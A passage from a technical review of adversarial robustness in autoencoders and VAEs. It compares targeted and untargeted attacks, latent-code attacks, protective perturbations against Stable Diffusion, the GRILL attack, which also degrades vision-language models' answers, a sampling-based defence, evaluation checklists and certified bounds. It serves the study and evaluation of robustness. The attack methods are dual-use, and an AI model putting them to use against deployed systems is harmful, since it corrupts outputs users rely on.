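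In 2022 Kuzina and colleagues added untargeted attacks on NVAE, but the two sets of results cannot be directly compared. The 2022 attacks used L-infinity budgets, whereas the same paper lists the 2021 budget as L2. An L-infinity budget of 0.05, which the 2022 paper uses for its example pictures, permits a larger L2 change than a budget of 1 on any image with more than 400 pixel values. The untargeted attacks were therefore allowed to change the images much more. The CelebA results are also a plot of similarities and include no similarity to a target for comparison.

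### Attacking the code directly

All these attacks changed the image, which the encoder then mapped to a new code. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen changed the code directly. Both of their attacks search the codes within a distance ε of the clean one. The untargeted attack looks for the code whose decoded image differs most from the clean reconstruction, while the targeted attack looks for the code whose decoded image is closest to an all-black image.

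Skipping the encoder tests a different part of the model. The stretch of the whole autoencoder combines the encoder's stretch and the decoder's, and an attack on the code sees only the decoder's. The two models below stretch a change in a single direction:

| | Encoder stretch | Decoder stretch | Output change from an input change of 0.1 | Output change from a code change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
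| Model C | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model D | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two are equally robust to an attack on the input, but D is four times as fragile under an attack on the code. The budget also loses its usual meaning when the code is attacked, because a change to the code has no visible size and the same ε is a larger step in a model whose codes lie closer together. The attacker can also reach codes that no image produces, including those in gaps in the latent space where the decoder had no training data.

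This kind of test suits a system that sends codes separately from images. In the bandwidth example of Kos and colleagues, someone could attack the input by posting an altered kitten image, or attack the code by tampering with the transmission between sender and receiver.

Lu and Chen ran both attacks on three kinds of VAE, which differ in the penalty that keeps their codes near the prior. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CelebA, with codes of 10, 30 and 128 numbers. Under the untargeted attack, reconstructions got steadily worse on all three datasets as the maximum length of the perturbation rose to 1 for digits and clothing and 2 for faces. The targeted attack made the standard VAE's reconstructed digits almost entirely black at a length of 1.

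Both attacks succeeded, but their results were very unlikely to differ, because an attack with a black target has nearly the same purpose as an untargeted one.

For the targeted attack they also computed an area score, modelled on the one by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, in which higher means more robust. They based one version on SSIM, a single-scale relative of MS-SSIM. On MNIST the three VAEs scored 0.31, 0.38 and 0.51, but in a later experiment with the same target and reference line, the highest- and lowest-scoring of these models both scored 0.18. There are no matching scores for the untargeted attack, so these results don't show whether the two attacks rank the models alike.

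Their later comparisons all use the black target. Deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders output a single code rather than a distribution, scored about 11% higher than matching VAEs on MNIST, but at most about 1% higher on clothing and faces. A stronger disentangling penalty gave worse results. As the β of a β-TCVAE rose from 1 to 50, its MNIST score fell from 0.084 to 0.074. Willetts and colleagues had found the opposite for attacks on the input.

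Both findings could be true. A stronger penalty may make the encoder less sensitive but require the decoder to expand smaller differences between codes, as in model D. But if the codes also moved closer together, a fixed ε became a larger attack relative to the distance between them. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by setting ε as a share of the typical distance between codes.

### Training on one attack and testing with the other

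If two attacks exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist one should also help against the other. Training against untargeted attacks should help against targeted ones because, by the triangle inequality, a limit on how far any perturbation can move the code also limits how close a targeted attack can bring it to its target. Training against a few chosen targets, however, does not guarantee resistance to attacks aimed at other targets.

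Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, provide some evidence. An image tokenizer is an autoencoder with a discrete code. Its encoder outputs a list of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and a decoder can rebuild the image from the result. Other models, including language models, also read these codes as input. The untargeted attack pushes the vectors away from their clean values before the replacement step, and the targeted attack pulls them towards the vectors of another image. (The paper calls both attacks "unsupervised", meaning that they need no labels.)

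The researchers retrained the encoder of the UniTok tokenizer on untargeted attacks alone, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They then ran targeted attacks at 4/255 and asked a language model to caption the attacked images. With the ordinary encoder, the model described the target images, captioning a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog and a train as a panda. With the retrained encoder, it still described the fruit and the train. The inequality predicts this transfer from untargeted to targeted attacks, but the evidence for it is a handful of example images without success rates.

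They also compared two kinds of target on UniTok. When the attacker aimed for another image, the reconstruction moved towards that image. When the attacker aimed only for another class label, the attack fooled the classifier, but the reconstruction stayed close to the original and the same classifier labelled it correctly.

Latent change is an even worse guide to harm when the codes are discrete. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on TiTok, another tokenizer, which uses 128 tokens per image. Even the attacks that failed to change a downstream classification changed 125 or 126 of the tokens on average.

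Lu and Chen had tried a similar transfer on a smaller scale. They trained a VAE's decoder on untargeted changes of length 0.05 to the code and then attacked it with the black target. A perceptual distance improved clearly, but SSIM improved only at small budgets and worsened at large ones. Training against one attack helped against the other mainly when the changes were close in size to those used in training.

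### Stable Diffusion

The most widely attacked VAE encoder today may be the one in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, in which an encoder compresses images into codes, a denoiser network learns to generate new codes from noise, and a decoder turns the codes into pictures. People can fine-tune such a model on a few photographs of someone and then generate fake ones. To prevent this, researchers perturb photographs before their owners post them, so the "attacker" here is the person protecting the picture.

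The encoder seems to be the fragile part. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, a 2025 paper on protective perturbations, applied a standard attack to the latent code instead of the image. The attack became much weaker without the encoder's gradients.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *PID*, ran two untargeted attacks on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, both with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. One moved the mean of the latent distribution as far as possible, and the other moved the variance. They then fine-tuned the generator on the attacked photographs and scored the faces it produced:

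| Training photographs | Face similarity score | Image quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48 | 4.3 |
| Random noise | 0.48 | 4.5 |
| Attack on the mean | 0.37 | −5.4 |
| Attack on the variance | 0.33 | −0.9 |

The attack on the mean covered the generated pictures in noisy texture, while the attack on the variance did more to stop the generator from learning the person's face. Camuto and colleagues found that attacks through the mean did much more harm in small VAEs, so their result does not hold for every model and use. Li and colleagues describe two earlier protections as targeted attacks on the mean alone.

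A direct comparison of targeted and untargeted protections comes from Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*. They gave every method an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The untargeted method ASPL, their strongest baseline, maximises the denoiser's error. Their targeted method, ACE, pushes the denoiser's output towards a fixed, high-contrast pattern, and ACE+ also pulls the encoder's code towards that pattern. They tested the protections against a tool that edits a single image and against fine-tuning on 20 images:

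| Protection | Similarity after editing, faces | Similarity after editing, paintings | "Bad picture" score after fine-tuning, faces | "Bad picture" score after fine-tuning, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.62 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| ASPL (untargeted) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 33.6 | 46.7 |
| ACE (targeted) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| ACE+ (targeted) | 0.69 | 0.29 | 35.7 | 48.5 |

Lower similarity and higher "bad picture" scores mean stronger protection. The targeted methods gave clearly stronger protection on edited faces. After fine-tuning, ACE scored below ASPL on both datasets, and ACE+ scored only slightly above ASPL. In a survey of 1,304 artists, ACE produced the worse picture in 55% of the examples, close to an even split.

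The targeted attack could do more damage here because ASPL, the untargeted attack, maximised the denoiser's error, while the evaluators measured the quality of the finished pictures. If both attacks had used the same distance at the same place, a perfect untargeted search could never have done less damage, since it is free to choose any output. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that an improbable image need not be ugly. They also suggest that a shared target gives all 20 training images the same flaw, which fine-tuning then reinforces. This could help to explain the results after fine-tuning, but not the larger gap in editing, where the tool uses one image and trains nothing.

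Having a target was not enough by itself, either. An earlier targeted version of ASPL did worse than the untargeted original, and when Zheng and colleagues tried it with three targets at 4/255, none degraded the pictures.

This study has the fullest figures at a single budget of any that compare the two attacks, but it provides little evidence about the autoencoder. ACE and ASPL both attack the denoiser, and only ACE+ has a term for the encoder's code. Adding that term strengthened the protection of edited faces (0.73 to 0.69) and weakened that of edited paintings (0.23 to 0.29). The paper's table includes one attack on the encoder alone, from a tool called PhotoGuard, which barely affected editing. Similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for faces and stayed at 0.62 for paintings. Zheng and colleagues classify this attack as untargeted, but Li and colleagues describe it as targeted.

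## Does little damage mean a robust model or a weak attack?

In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, PhotoGuard's attack on Stable Diffusion's encoder barely changed the edited pictures. Either no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or a harmful one exists and the attack failed to find it. The score alone doesn't show which is true, because it measures only the damage this attack caused, and the maximum possible within the budget may be much larger.

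Heavy damage therefore proves that a model is fragile, but light damage by itself is little evidence that the model is robust. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about classifiers, for which a poor search gives only a lower bound on the true risk. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator who runs the usual fixed set of attacks cannot tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

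Weak attacks have often made classifiers look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 published models with a set of four attacks. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than originally reported. One CIFAR10 classifier kept about 80% accuracy under a gradient attack with the most common objective, but only 40% under all four attacks. Its class scores were so far apart that the computer rounded nearly all of the gradient to zero. Dividing every score by the same constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the gradient attack much more effective.

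### How a layer can hide a weakness

In 2025, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argued that gradients also fade in autoencoders, for a different reason, and they built an attack to counter this. They call it GRILL, for "gradient signal restoration in ill-conditioned layers". A layer is ill-conditioned if it stretches some directions far more than others. Earlier work on robustness mostly concerned the largest singular values, which let small perturbations grow. GRILL addresses the ones close to zero, which can mislead an evaluator as follows:

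1. The attacker computes the damage at the output and passes its gradient back through the network, one layer at a time.
2. At each layer, the part of the gradient along a given direction shrinks or grows by that layer's singular value. A singular value near zero leaves almost nothing of it.
3. The updates to the perturbation then ignore that direction, and the search settles for the damage available along the others.
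4. The evaluator sees a low, steady damage score and concludes that the model is robust.

GRILL's objective also includes the damage inside the network. Let D_out be the distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and let D_k be the distance between the clean and attacked values after layer k. For a network with n layers, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le c} \; D_{\text{out}} \, \big(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_{n-1}\big)$$

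By the product rule, the gradient of this objective is

$$\Big(\sum_k D_k\Big)\nabla D_{\text{out}} \;+\; D_{\text{out}} \sum_k \nabla D_k$$

The first term contains the output gradient, which an ill-conditioned layer may have shrunk. The second contains the gradients of the intermediate damages. The gradient of D_1 passes back through only the first layer, so an ill-conditioned later layer cannot shrink it.

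For example, suppose a network has three layers, and the second almost wipes out changes along one direction. At some point in the search, a small step along this direction, P, or along an ordinary direction, Q, raises the damage at these rates:

| | Damage after layer 1 | Damage after layer 2 | Damage at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction P | 2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Direction Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

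An attack on the output alone gives P a hundredth of the weight of Q. Suppose the output damage so far is 0.5 and the two intermediate damages add up to 2. GRILL's gradient is then 2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 2.002 ≈ 1.02 along P and 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 along Q, so P gets about a third of the weight of Q.

This helps only if the output responds more strongly further along P. If the network were exactly linear, the output would never respond much to P, and any budget used there would be wasted. In a real network, the second layer may respond much more strongly once its input has moved some distance, but an attack guided only by the output gradient has nothing to direct it that far. GRILL therefore assumes that large changes inside the network will eventually produce large changes in the output.

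The second term is also limited, because it is multiplied by the output damage and so stays weak while that damage is tiny. At zero perturbation the whole gradient is zero, so the attacker still has to start from random noise.

### Stronger attacks on five autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders, including a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of images. They built universal perturbations under L-infinity budgets and tried three distances (L2, Wasserstein and cosine) for each objective. They scored each configuration by its L2 damage at the output on 2,000 images. The table compares GRILL with the strongest ordinary attack on each model.

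| Model | Layers with near-zero singular values | Extra damage from GRILL |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Many | 38–57% |
| DiffAE | Mainly the last encoder layer | 14–16% |
| β-TCVAE | None extreme | Up to 13% |
| Beta-VAE | None extreme | About none |
| Masked autoencoder | None extreme | About none |

GRILL's advantage is largest where the layers are most ill-conditioned, as the explanation predicts. The β-TCVAE is an exception, which the researchers take as a sign that GRILL does more than repair gradients.

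However, the comparison lacks an output-space baseline on NVAE and DiffAE, where decoding is slow. GRILL was compared only with latent-space attacks on these models, so the results show that latent-space attacks miss a good deal of damage, but not that an output-space attack would have missed it too. On the β-TCVAE, GRILL's strongest rival was an output-space attack, and the reversed ranking of the DRAW models shows how badly a latent-space attack can fail where an output-space attack succeeds. NVAE and DiffAE are also the two models with the worst layers, so part of the pattern in the table may come from the missing baseline.

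GRILL also ran on the encoder alone for these two models, so the multiplier D_out cannot have been the damage to the reconstructed image. It was presumably the damage to the latent code. The full objective, which measures damage at the output, has been tested only on the three models where it gained 13% or less.

### Is the vanishing gradient really to blame?

To test their explanation, the researchers removed the multiplier from the objective and maximised only the sum of the intermediate damages. This attack did less damage than GRILL on both NVAE and DiffAE, with an especially large gap on NVAE. They conclude that the multiplier keeps the search going when gradients become small.

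The formula does not quite support that reading. At any one step the multiplier is a single number, so it rescales the summed gradient without changing its direction. If the gradient of D_out had vanished completely, the gradients of GRILL and the plain sum would point the same way. GRILL's advantage must come from the other term, which still contains a useful gradient of D_out, or from the multiplier weighting some steps more than others. The experiment is good evidence that the product works better than the sum, but weaker evidence about why it does.

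They also plotted histograms of the gradients during the search. Nearly all the values were close to zero with the ordinary attacks, but they were larger and more widely spread with GRILL. The larger values are weak evidence of a better attack, because multiplying any objective by 100 makes its gradients 100 times larger without improving the attack. All the attacks also used Adam, an optimiser that divides each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly would hardly slow the search unless the values became too small for the computer to handle. The shape of the histograms is more informative. GRILL's had lower kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution combines a sharp peak with long tails and doesn't change when every value is multiplied by a constant. GRILL therefore spread the gradient over more pixels as well as making it larger.

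Two more results fit the idea that the intermediate layers supply useful information. On NVAE, the attack grew steadily stronger as the researchers included more of the layers in the sum, from 30% to 100%. It also improved when they gave less weight to the worst-conditioned layers.

GRILL did more damage without extra computation. On both NVAE and DiffAE, each of its steps takes as many arithmetic operations as a step of the latent-space attack. The ordinary attacks levelled off early, at less damage than GRILL reached. They caught up when larger perturbations were allowed, which suggests that evaluators are most likely to overrate a model when they test the faint perturbations they care about most.

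At small perturbation budgets, GRILL also degraded the answers of two language models that read images, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, more than existing attacks did. However, the researchers measured this systematically only on Gemma 3.

### A defence that corrects the latent code

A defence can also make an attack's search harder, so it is difficult to tell how much protection the defence really gives. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues proposed a defence for VAEs that corrects the latent code before decoding it, without changing the trained model.

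The encoder makes a quick guess at which codes could explain an image, and an attack exploits errors in that guess. The decoder provides a way to check it. If a faintly altered 7 still looks like a 7, a code that decodes to a 7 explains it better than the code to which the attacker has steered the encoder. The defence therefore searches for codes with a low value of

$$U(z) = -\log p(x+\delta\,|\,z) - \log p(z)$$

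which are codes that the prior considers plausible and from which the decoder would produce something like the attacked image.

The search uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats the code as a ball on a landscape whose height is U. The defender starts the ball at the encoder's code, gives it a random push, follows its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that favours low U. On MNIST, the defender repeats this 500 times, with 20 steps each time. This gives a random sample of good codes rather than the single best one.

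Kuzina and colleagues also derived a bound on the distance that remains between the corrected codes for the attacked image and the encoder's codes for the clean one. The bound is the sum of three terms, the first of which shrinks as the sampler runs longer. The second depends on how well the encoder approximates the right distribution for the clean image, not on the attack. The third shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller, but the proof covers only vanishingly small perturbations, so we can infer little from it about an attack at a fixed budget.

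They tested the defence with untargeted attacks on the encoder. The table gives the MS-SSIM similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions, first without the defence and then with it. Color MNIST consists of MNIST digits in seven colours.

| Dataset | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Color MNIST | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 |

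The defence also lowered the error on clean images, from 579 to 478 on MNIST, so the model does not just appear robust because its reconstructions are blurry. But on unattacked MNIST digits, the score of a classifier that uses the latent codes fell from 0.90 to 0.76. The defence also increased the time needed to process one face with NVAE from 0.4 seconds to 63 seconds with 1,000 sampling steps.

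### Attacking the defence itself

The attacker in these tests did not know about the sampler. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that such tests are of very limited use, because researchers have tuned existing attacks to existing defences and a new defence may stop them for accidental reasons. They call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator optimises with full knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work this can involve. For each of thirteen published defences, it identifies possible weak points from the defence's paper and code, assesses whether the original evaluation was adequate and, if not, examines how to build a stronger attack.

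Kuzina and colleagues tried their own adaptive attack, which maximised the distance between the clean and attacked codes after sampling and reran the sampler after every update. The attack failed, in that the two reconstructions were about as similar as the two inputs. At very large budgets it changed the output, but only by turning the input itself from a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

This failure is weak evidence for the defence. The sampler takes a different random path on each run, so the gradient's direction varies somewhat. Kuzina and colleagues suggest that this randomness makes the model harder to attack, but an attacker can average it out. Croce and Hein did so with three classifiers with random components, averaging 20 gradients for each step. All three were less robust than their papers had reported, two of them by more than 20 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing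 the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Kuzina and colleagues left more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later examined this with GRILL. They added the sampler to all five autoencoders and optimised both GRILL and the strongest ordinary attack against the defended models. GRILL did up to 102% more damage on NVAE, 78% more on the beta-VAE, 35% more on the β-TCVAE and 15% more on DiffAE, but no more on the masked autoencoder. They attribute this last result to the masked autoencoder's deterministic code, for which the defence is less effective.

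On the beta-VAE without the defence, GRILL and the ordinary attacks did about equal damage, so an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the ordinary attacks were good enough. With the defence, the ordinary attacks missed a large share of the damage that GRILL could do. The researchers attribute this to the sampler, which acts on the latent code and suppresses the signal there, while GRILL still receives gradients from earlier layers.

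The percentages make the defence look worse than it is. Both attacks did less damage to the defended models than to the undefended ones, so the 102% gain is relative to a smaller amount of damage. The sampler seems to protect these models, but less than it appeared to under the ordinary attacks. Nobody knows how much further a better attack would reduce this estimate of its protection.

### Can targeted attacks check an untargeted search?

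An untargeted attack can do less damage than a targeted one with the same budget because its search may get stuck, although in theory it always does at least as much. Carlini and colleagues note that, when evaluating a classifier, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than running a single untargeted attack.

Gowal and colleagues turned this into a method called MultiTargeted. At each restart, the attacker chooses a different wrong class and raises its score relative to the correct class's score. The attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, even one the attacker wasn't targeting.

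Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a classifier whose input is a single number. The correct class has two rivals. Raising the input increases the first rival's score, but never enough to overtake the correct class within the budget. Lowering the input lets the second rival win. An ordinary attack favours whichever rival is currently ahead, so if it starts from a high input, it keeps raising the input and fails. With two random starts, it fails both times in a quarter of cases. An attack that targets each rival once always succeeds. They prove that this holds for any classifier that is exactly linear within the budget, as long as the attacker has one restart for each wrong class.

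MultiTargeted's experimental results are good but not uniform. On a well-known CIFAR10 classifier, it lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for an ordinary attack with equal computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a model with extra noise-removing blocks had looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary attacks, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. On MNIST, the ordinary attack did slightly better, apparently because that model is far from linear and the number of random starts mattered more than the objective.

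Croce and Hein found the same split. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, the targeted version of one of their attacks was stronger than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12 percentage points, and the targeted version of another was stronger in 29 of 32. On MNIST, the untargeted versions mostly did better. Some of the targeted attacks' advantage may come from extra attempts, since they ran once for each of nine classes, while the untargeted attacks had only five restarts.

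The same check would be easy to run on an autoencoder. The evaluator runs attacks at several targets and measures how far each one moves the reconstruction from the clean one, whether or not it reaches its target. If an untargeted search finds damage of 0.2 and a targeted attack moves the output by 0.5 without coming near its target, the untargeted search found at most 40% of the maximum damage. If no targeted attack does more damage than the untargeted one, the evaluator has somewhat more reason to trust the untargeted result, but no proof.

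An autoencoder has no short list of wrong classes, so the guarantee for linear classifiers does not carry over. A weaker one does. Suppose the attacker picks a direction u in the space of outputs and pushes the reconstruction as far as possible along it. If the worst perturbation moves the output by D, at an angle θ to u, then a perfect search along u finds damage of at least

$$D \cos\theta$$

because the worst perturbation is itself one of the candidates. A direction within 60 degrees of the right one therefore guarantees at least half of the maximum. A random direction guarantees very little. Among 784 pixels, the cosine of its angle with any given direction is typically about 1/28. Better choices would be the directions from the clean reconstruction towards the reconstructions of other images, or the directions that the decoder stretches most.

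No published study of autoencoders seems to have used targeted attacks as a check in this way. Kuzina and colleagues came close in 2021, when they ran both attacks on the same Fashion MNIST models under the same budget. But they reported separate averages, and the check requires comparing the largest damage from each attack image by image.

### What a credible evaluation reports

Carlini and colleagues' paper includes a long checklist for testing the defences of classifiers, with a warning not to follow it mechanically. Much of it applies to autoencoders with small changes. A reader who wants to know whether a low damage score means anything should look for the following:

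- *Restarts.* Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier research. The evaluator should keep the most damaging result for each image.

- *Convergence.* Doubling the number of steps should not increase the damage, and a plot of damage against steps should level off. This is necessary but not sufficient. The ordinary attacks on NVAE also levelled off, well below the damage that GRILL found.

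- *Several objectives.* For an autoencoder, these should include at least one output-space and one latent-space attack, and preferably one that uses the intermediate layers. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single objective was reliable for classifiers and that switching between objectives within one run made attacks stronger. Different attacks also succeed on different images, so the evaluator should take the maximum over all of them for each image before averaging.

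- *A search without gradients.* Random noise and other gradient-free searches should do less damage than a gradient attack. If they do more, the gradients are misleading the search.

- *A curve over budgets.* The damage found should never fall as the budget grows. Once the budget is large enough to turn the image into some other real image, the damage should be at least the distance between the clean reconstructions of the two. Scionis and colleagues add that a single budget can give an unstable ranking. When they varied the L2 budget for a set of CIFAR10 classifiers, 17 of the models moved by five places or more.

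- *A model with a known answer.* Carlini and colleagues advise trying a new attack on models that are known to be weak. An evaluator of autoencoders can also use a purely linear one, for which the largest singular value times the L2 budget gives the exact maximum damage.

- *An adaptive attack on any defence.* It should cover the whole defended model and average over any randomness.

- *The code and the amount of computation.* Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on classifiers, giving each the same number of passes through the model. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any of them had found. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of objective.

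## Can the worst case be bounded without running an attack?

Even a careful evaluation measures only the damage that its attacks found, and the worst perturbation may do more. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. If the best attack moves a reconstruction by 2 and a certificate for the same budget rules out anything above 5, the maximum damage lies between 2 and 5, and a better attack can raise the lower figure.

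*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, contrasts a bound of this kind with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand attacks but gives no formal guarantee. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a paper on networks that steer cars, points out that "certified" means only that a bound stayed under a threshold, not that anyone has approved the system for use.

### A safety margin from a formula

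A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same. For VAEs, Camuto and colleagues use the radius r mentioned earlier. They call a model r-robust to a perturbation δ if

$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le r\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the clean one. For a VAE, the clean reconstruction here is the decoder's output for the mean code. The margin R is the length below which every perturbation meets this condition, and their theorem gives a lower bound on it:

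$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

plus terms that vanish for small perturbations. Here σ_min is the smallest spread that the encoder gives to any latent number, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when nobody attacks. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts p into a number of standard deviations. J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and its Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

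With a smallest spread of 0.5, a probability of 0.9 and a norm of 4, the margin is 0.5 × 1.28 / 4, or about 0.16. The proof gets there as follows:

1. The codes that the encoder samples for the clean image form a cloud, and 90% of them decode to within r of the clean reconstruction.
2. An attack shifts the cloud. The proof allows for the worst possible decoder, in which all the bad codes lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the shift and in the direction where the cloud is narrowest.
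3. If 10% of the cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary is 1.28 spreads from the centre, a distance of 0.64. A shift of 0.64 therefore puts half the cloud on the wrong side.
4. The encoder moves the mean by at most about four times the length of the perturbation, so a shift of 0.64 takes a perturbation of at least 0.16.

The last step is conservative because the Frobenius norm combines the stretch in all directions, while an attacker can use only one direction at a time. For a Jacobian with 20 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is about 4.5 times the largest singular value, so the margin could be about 4.5 times as long.

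The last step also keeps the guarantee from being strict, because it assumes that the encoder stretches changes equally all the way out to the margin. If the stretch grew with distance from the clean image, as Roth and colleagues found in classifiers, a perturbation shorter than 0.16 could shift the code by more than 0.64. For networks built from linear pieces, such as those with ReLU activations, the bound is exact if the whole margin fits inside one piece, but the formula can't be used to check this. The theorem also assumes that the attack changes only the mean. The formula therefore gives a well-founded estimate of the margin, but it certifies robustness only against very small perturbations.

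The evaluator has to choose r large enough to cover the sampling noise. The paper's condition is that r must exceed √2 times the square root of the summed variances of the output pixels. The paper presents this condition as necessary, but the inequality in its proof shows only that it is sufficient. For example, if only one pixel varies, with standard deviation s, half of all reconstructions lie within 0.67s of the mean, but the condition requires r to exceed 1.41s.

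### Testing the formula with spread and β

Camuto and colleagues compared the formula with margins they estimated from maximum-damage attacks, for five trained networks and 25 images on each dataset. The formula's values rose almost linearly with the estimated margins, even when the attack could change the spread as well as the mean. Images with larger estimated margins also lost less log-likelihood under attack.

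To test the role of the spread, they trained MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every spread. With r = 4, the estimated margin grew with the constant, and the original image stayed more probable under attack. They did not run a matching experiment on the Jacobian because penalising its norm in training made the models worse at generating images, which made them hard to compare.

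Raising β should also widen the spread. They prove that the best latent distribution for a beta-VAE is

$$q(z|x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

so a higher β gives the image less weight against the prior. Suppose the prior has spread 1 and the image alone would fix a latent number to within 0.1. Keeping the decoder the same, the best spread is about 0.03 at β = 0.1, 0.10 at β = 1 and 0.30 at β = 10.

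They trained models at these three values of β. On MNIST, the estimated margins rose with β across the dataset, and the original image kept a high likelihood at high β even under large maximum-damage attacks. The encoder's spread also grew, as predicted. The Jacobian's norm fell as β rose according to the main text, but increased according to the captions in the appendix. The captions are probably wrong, since they present the increase as support for a theory that predicts a decrease.

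Widening the spread helps only up to a point, because noisier codes also lower p. If doubling the spread to 1 in the earlier example cut p from 0.9 to 0.6, the margin would shrink from 0.16 to 0.06. The margin is zero at p = 0.5, and below that the model fails the test even without an attack. Too large a β makes a VAE fail this test in the same way, and the value at which this happens depends on r.

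The paper does not discuss an exception that occurs when β is very high. If β is so high that the decoder ignores the code, every reconstruction is identical, p is 1 and the margin is unlimited, so a model that always outputs the grey square passes this test too.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kuzina and colleagues, who found that β values up to 10 gave no protection on Fashion MNIST. The results may differ because a model with a wider margin can still fail badly once a perturbation exceeds that margin.

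### A guarantee fixed before training

Barrett and colleagues removed the first-order approximation by capping the stretch everywhere instead of measuring it at one image. The cap applies to the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. They forced every layer's matrix to have singular values of 1, used an activation that sorts numbers within small groups and never stretches distances, and then multiplied each layer's output by a fixed factor. In a three-layer network with a cap of 5, this factor is the cube root of 5, about 1.7.

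They also fix the encoder's spreads in advance. Let a be the cap on the decoder, b the cap on the encoder's mean, ‖σ‖ the length of the list of spreads and ε the required probability of staying within r (0.5 for r-robustness). For every possible image, the margin is then at least

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

Everything in this formula is known before training starts. With both caps at 5, r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the guaranteed margin is 0.22. Without sampling noise, the output could move at most 25 times as far as the input, so any perturbation shorter than 8/25 = 0.32 would be safe. Nearly all of the gap between 0.32 and 0.22 comes from a crude inequality in the proof. Doubling both caps to 10 cuts the guarantee to 0.05. (The paper derives a second bound as well, and the guarantee is whichever is longer. With caps of 5 and a 10-number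 code, the second one gives 0.16 if the required probability rises to 0.9.)

A larger spread shortens this margin but lengthens the one from Camuto and colleagues. Their proof allows the decoder to have arbitrarily sharp jumps, which noise in the code smooths out. A capped decoder has no such jumps, so noise only adds to the movement of its output. In Barrett and colleagues' experiments, the spread had little effect on the estimated margin compared with the caps.

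The guarantee holds, but it is modest. A perturbation of length 0.22 has the same length as a change of 0.008 to every pixel of a digit, and r = 8 allows an output in which 64 white pixels have turned black.

With r = 8, the margins estimated by attack were larger on average for VAEs at every cap tested than for a standard VAE. All the estimates were above the certified values, often far above. The comparison also checks the certificate, because an attack that succeeded inside the certified margin would have exposed an error in the proof or the code. In the example images, maximum-damage attacks of length up to 3 spoiled the standard VAE's reconstructions but not those of the capped one.

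They also ran targeted latent-space attacks that tried to turn a 7 into a 2, on a standard VAE and on one with caps of 5. The attacks came closer to the 2 on both models as the budget grew, but at each budget they were less successful on the capped model. The evidence is a set of example images, without success rates.

Besides making reconstructions worse, the caps change the latent space. A decoder whose output can change only slowly as the code changes needs codes that are far apart to produce different images, and the capped models spread their codes well beyond the prior. Codes sampled from the prior then often fall where the decoder has had no training, which is bad for generating new images. Raising β reduced this spreading.

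### One certificate for both kinds of attack

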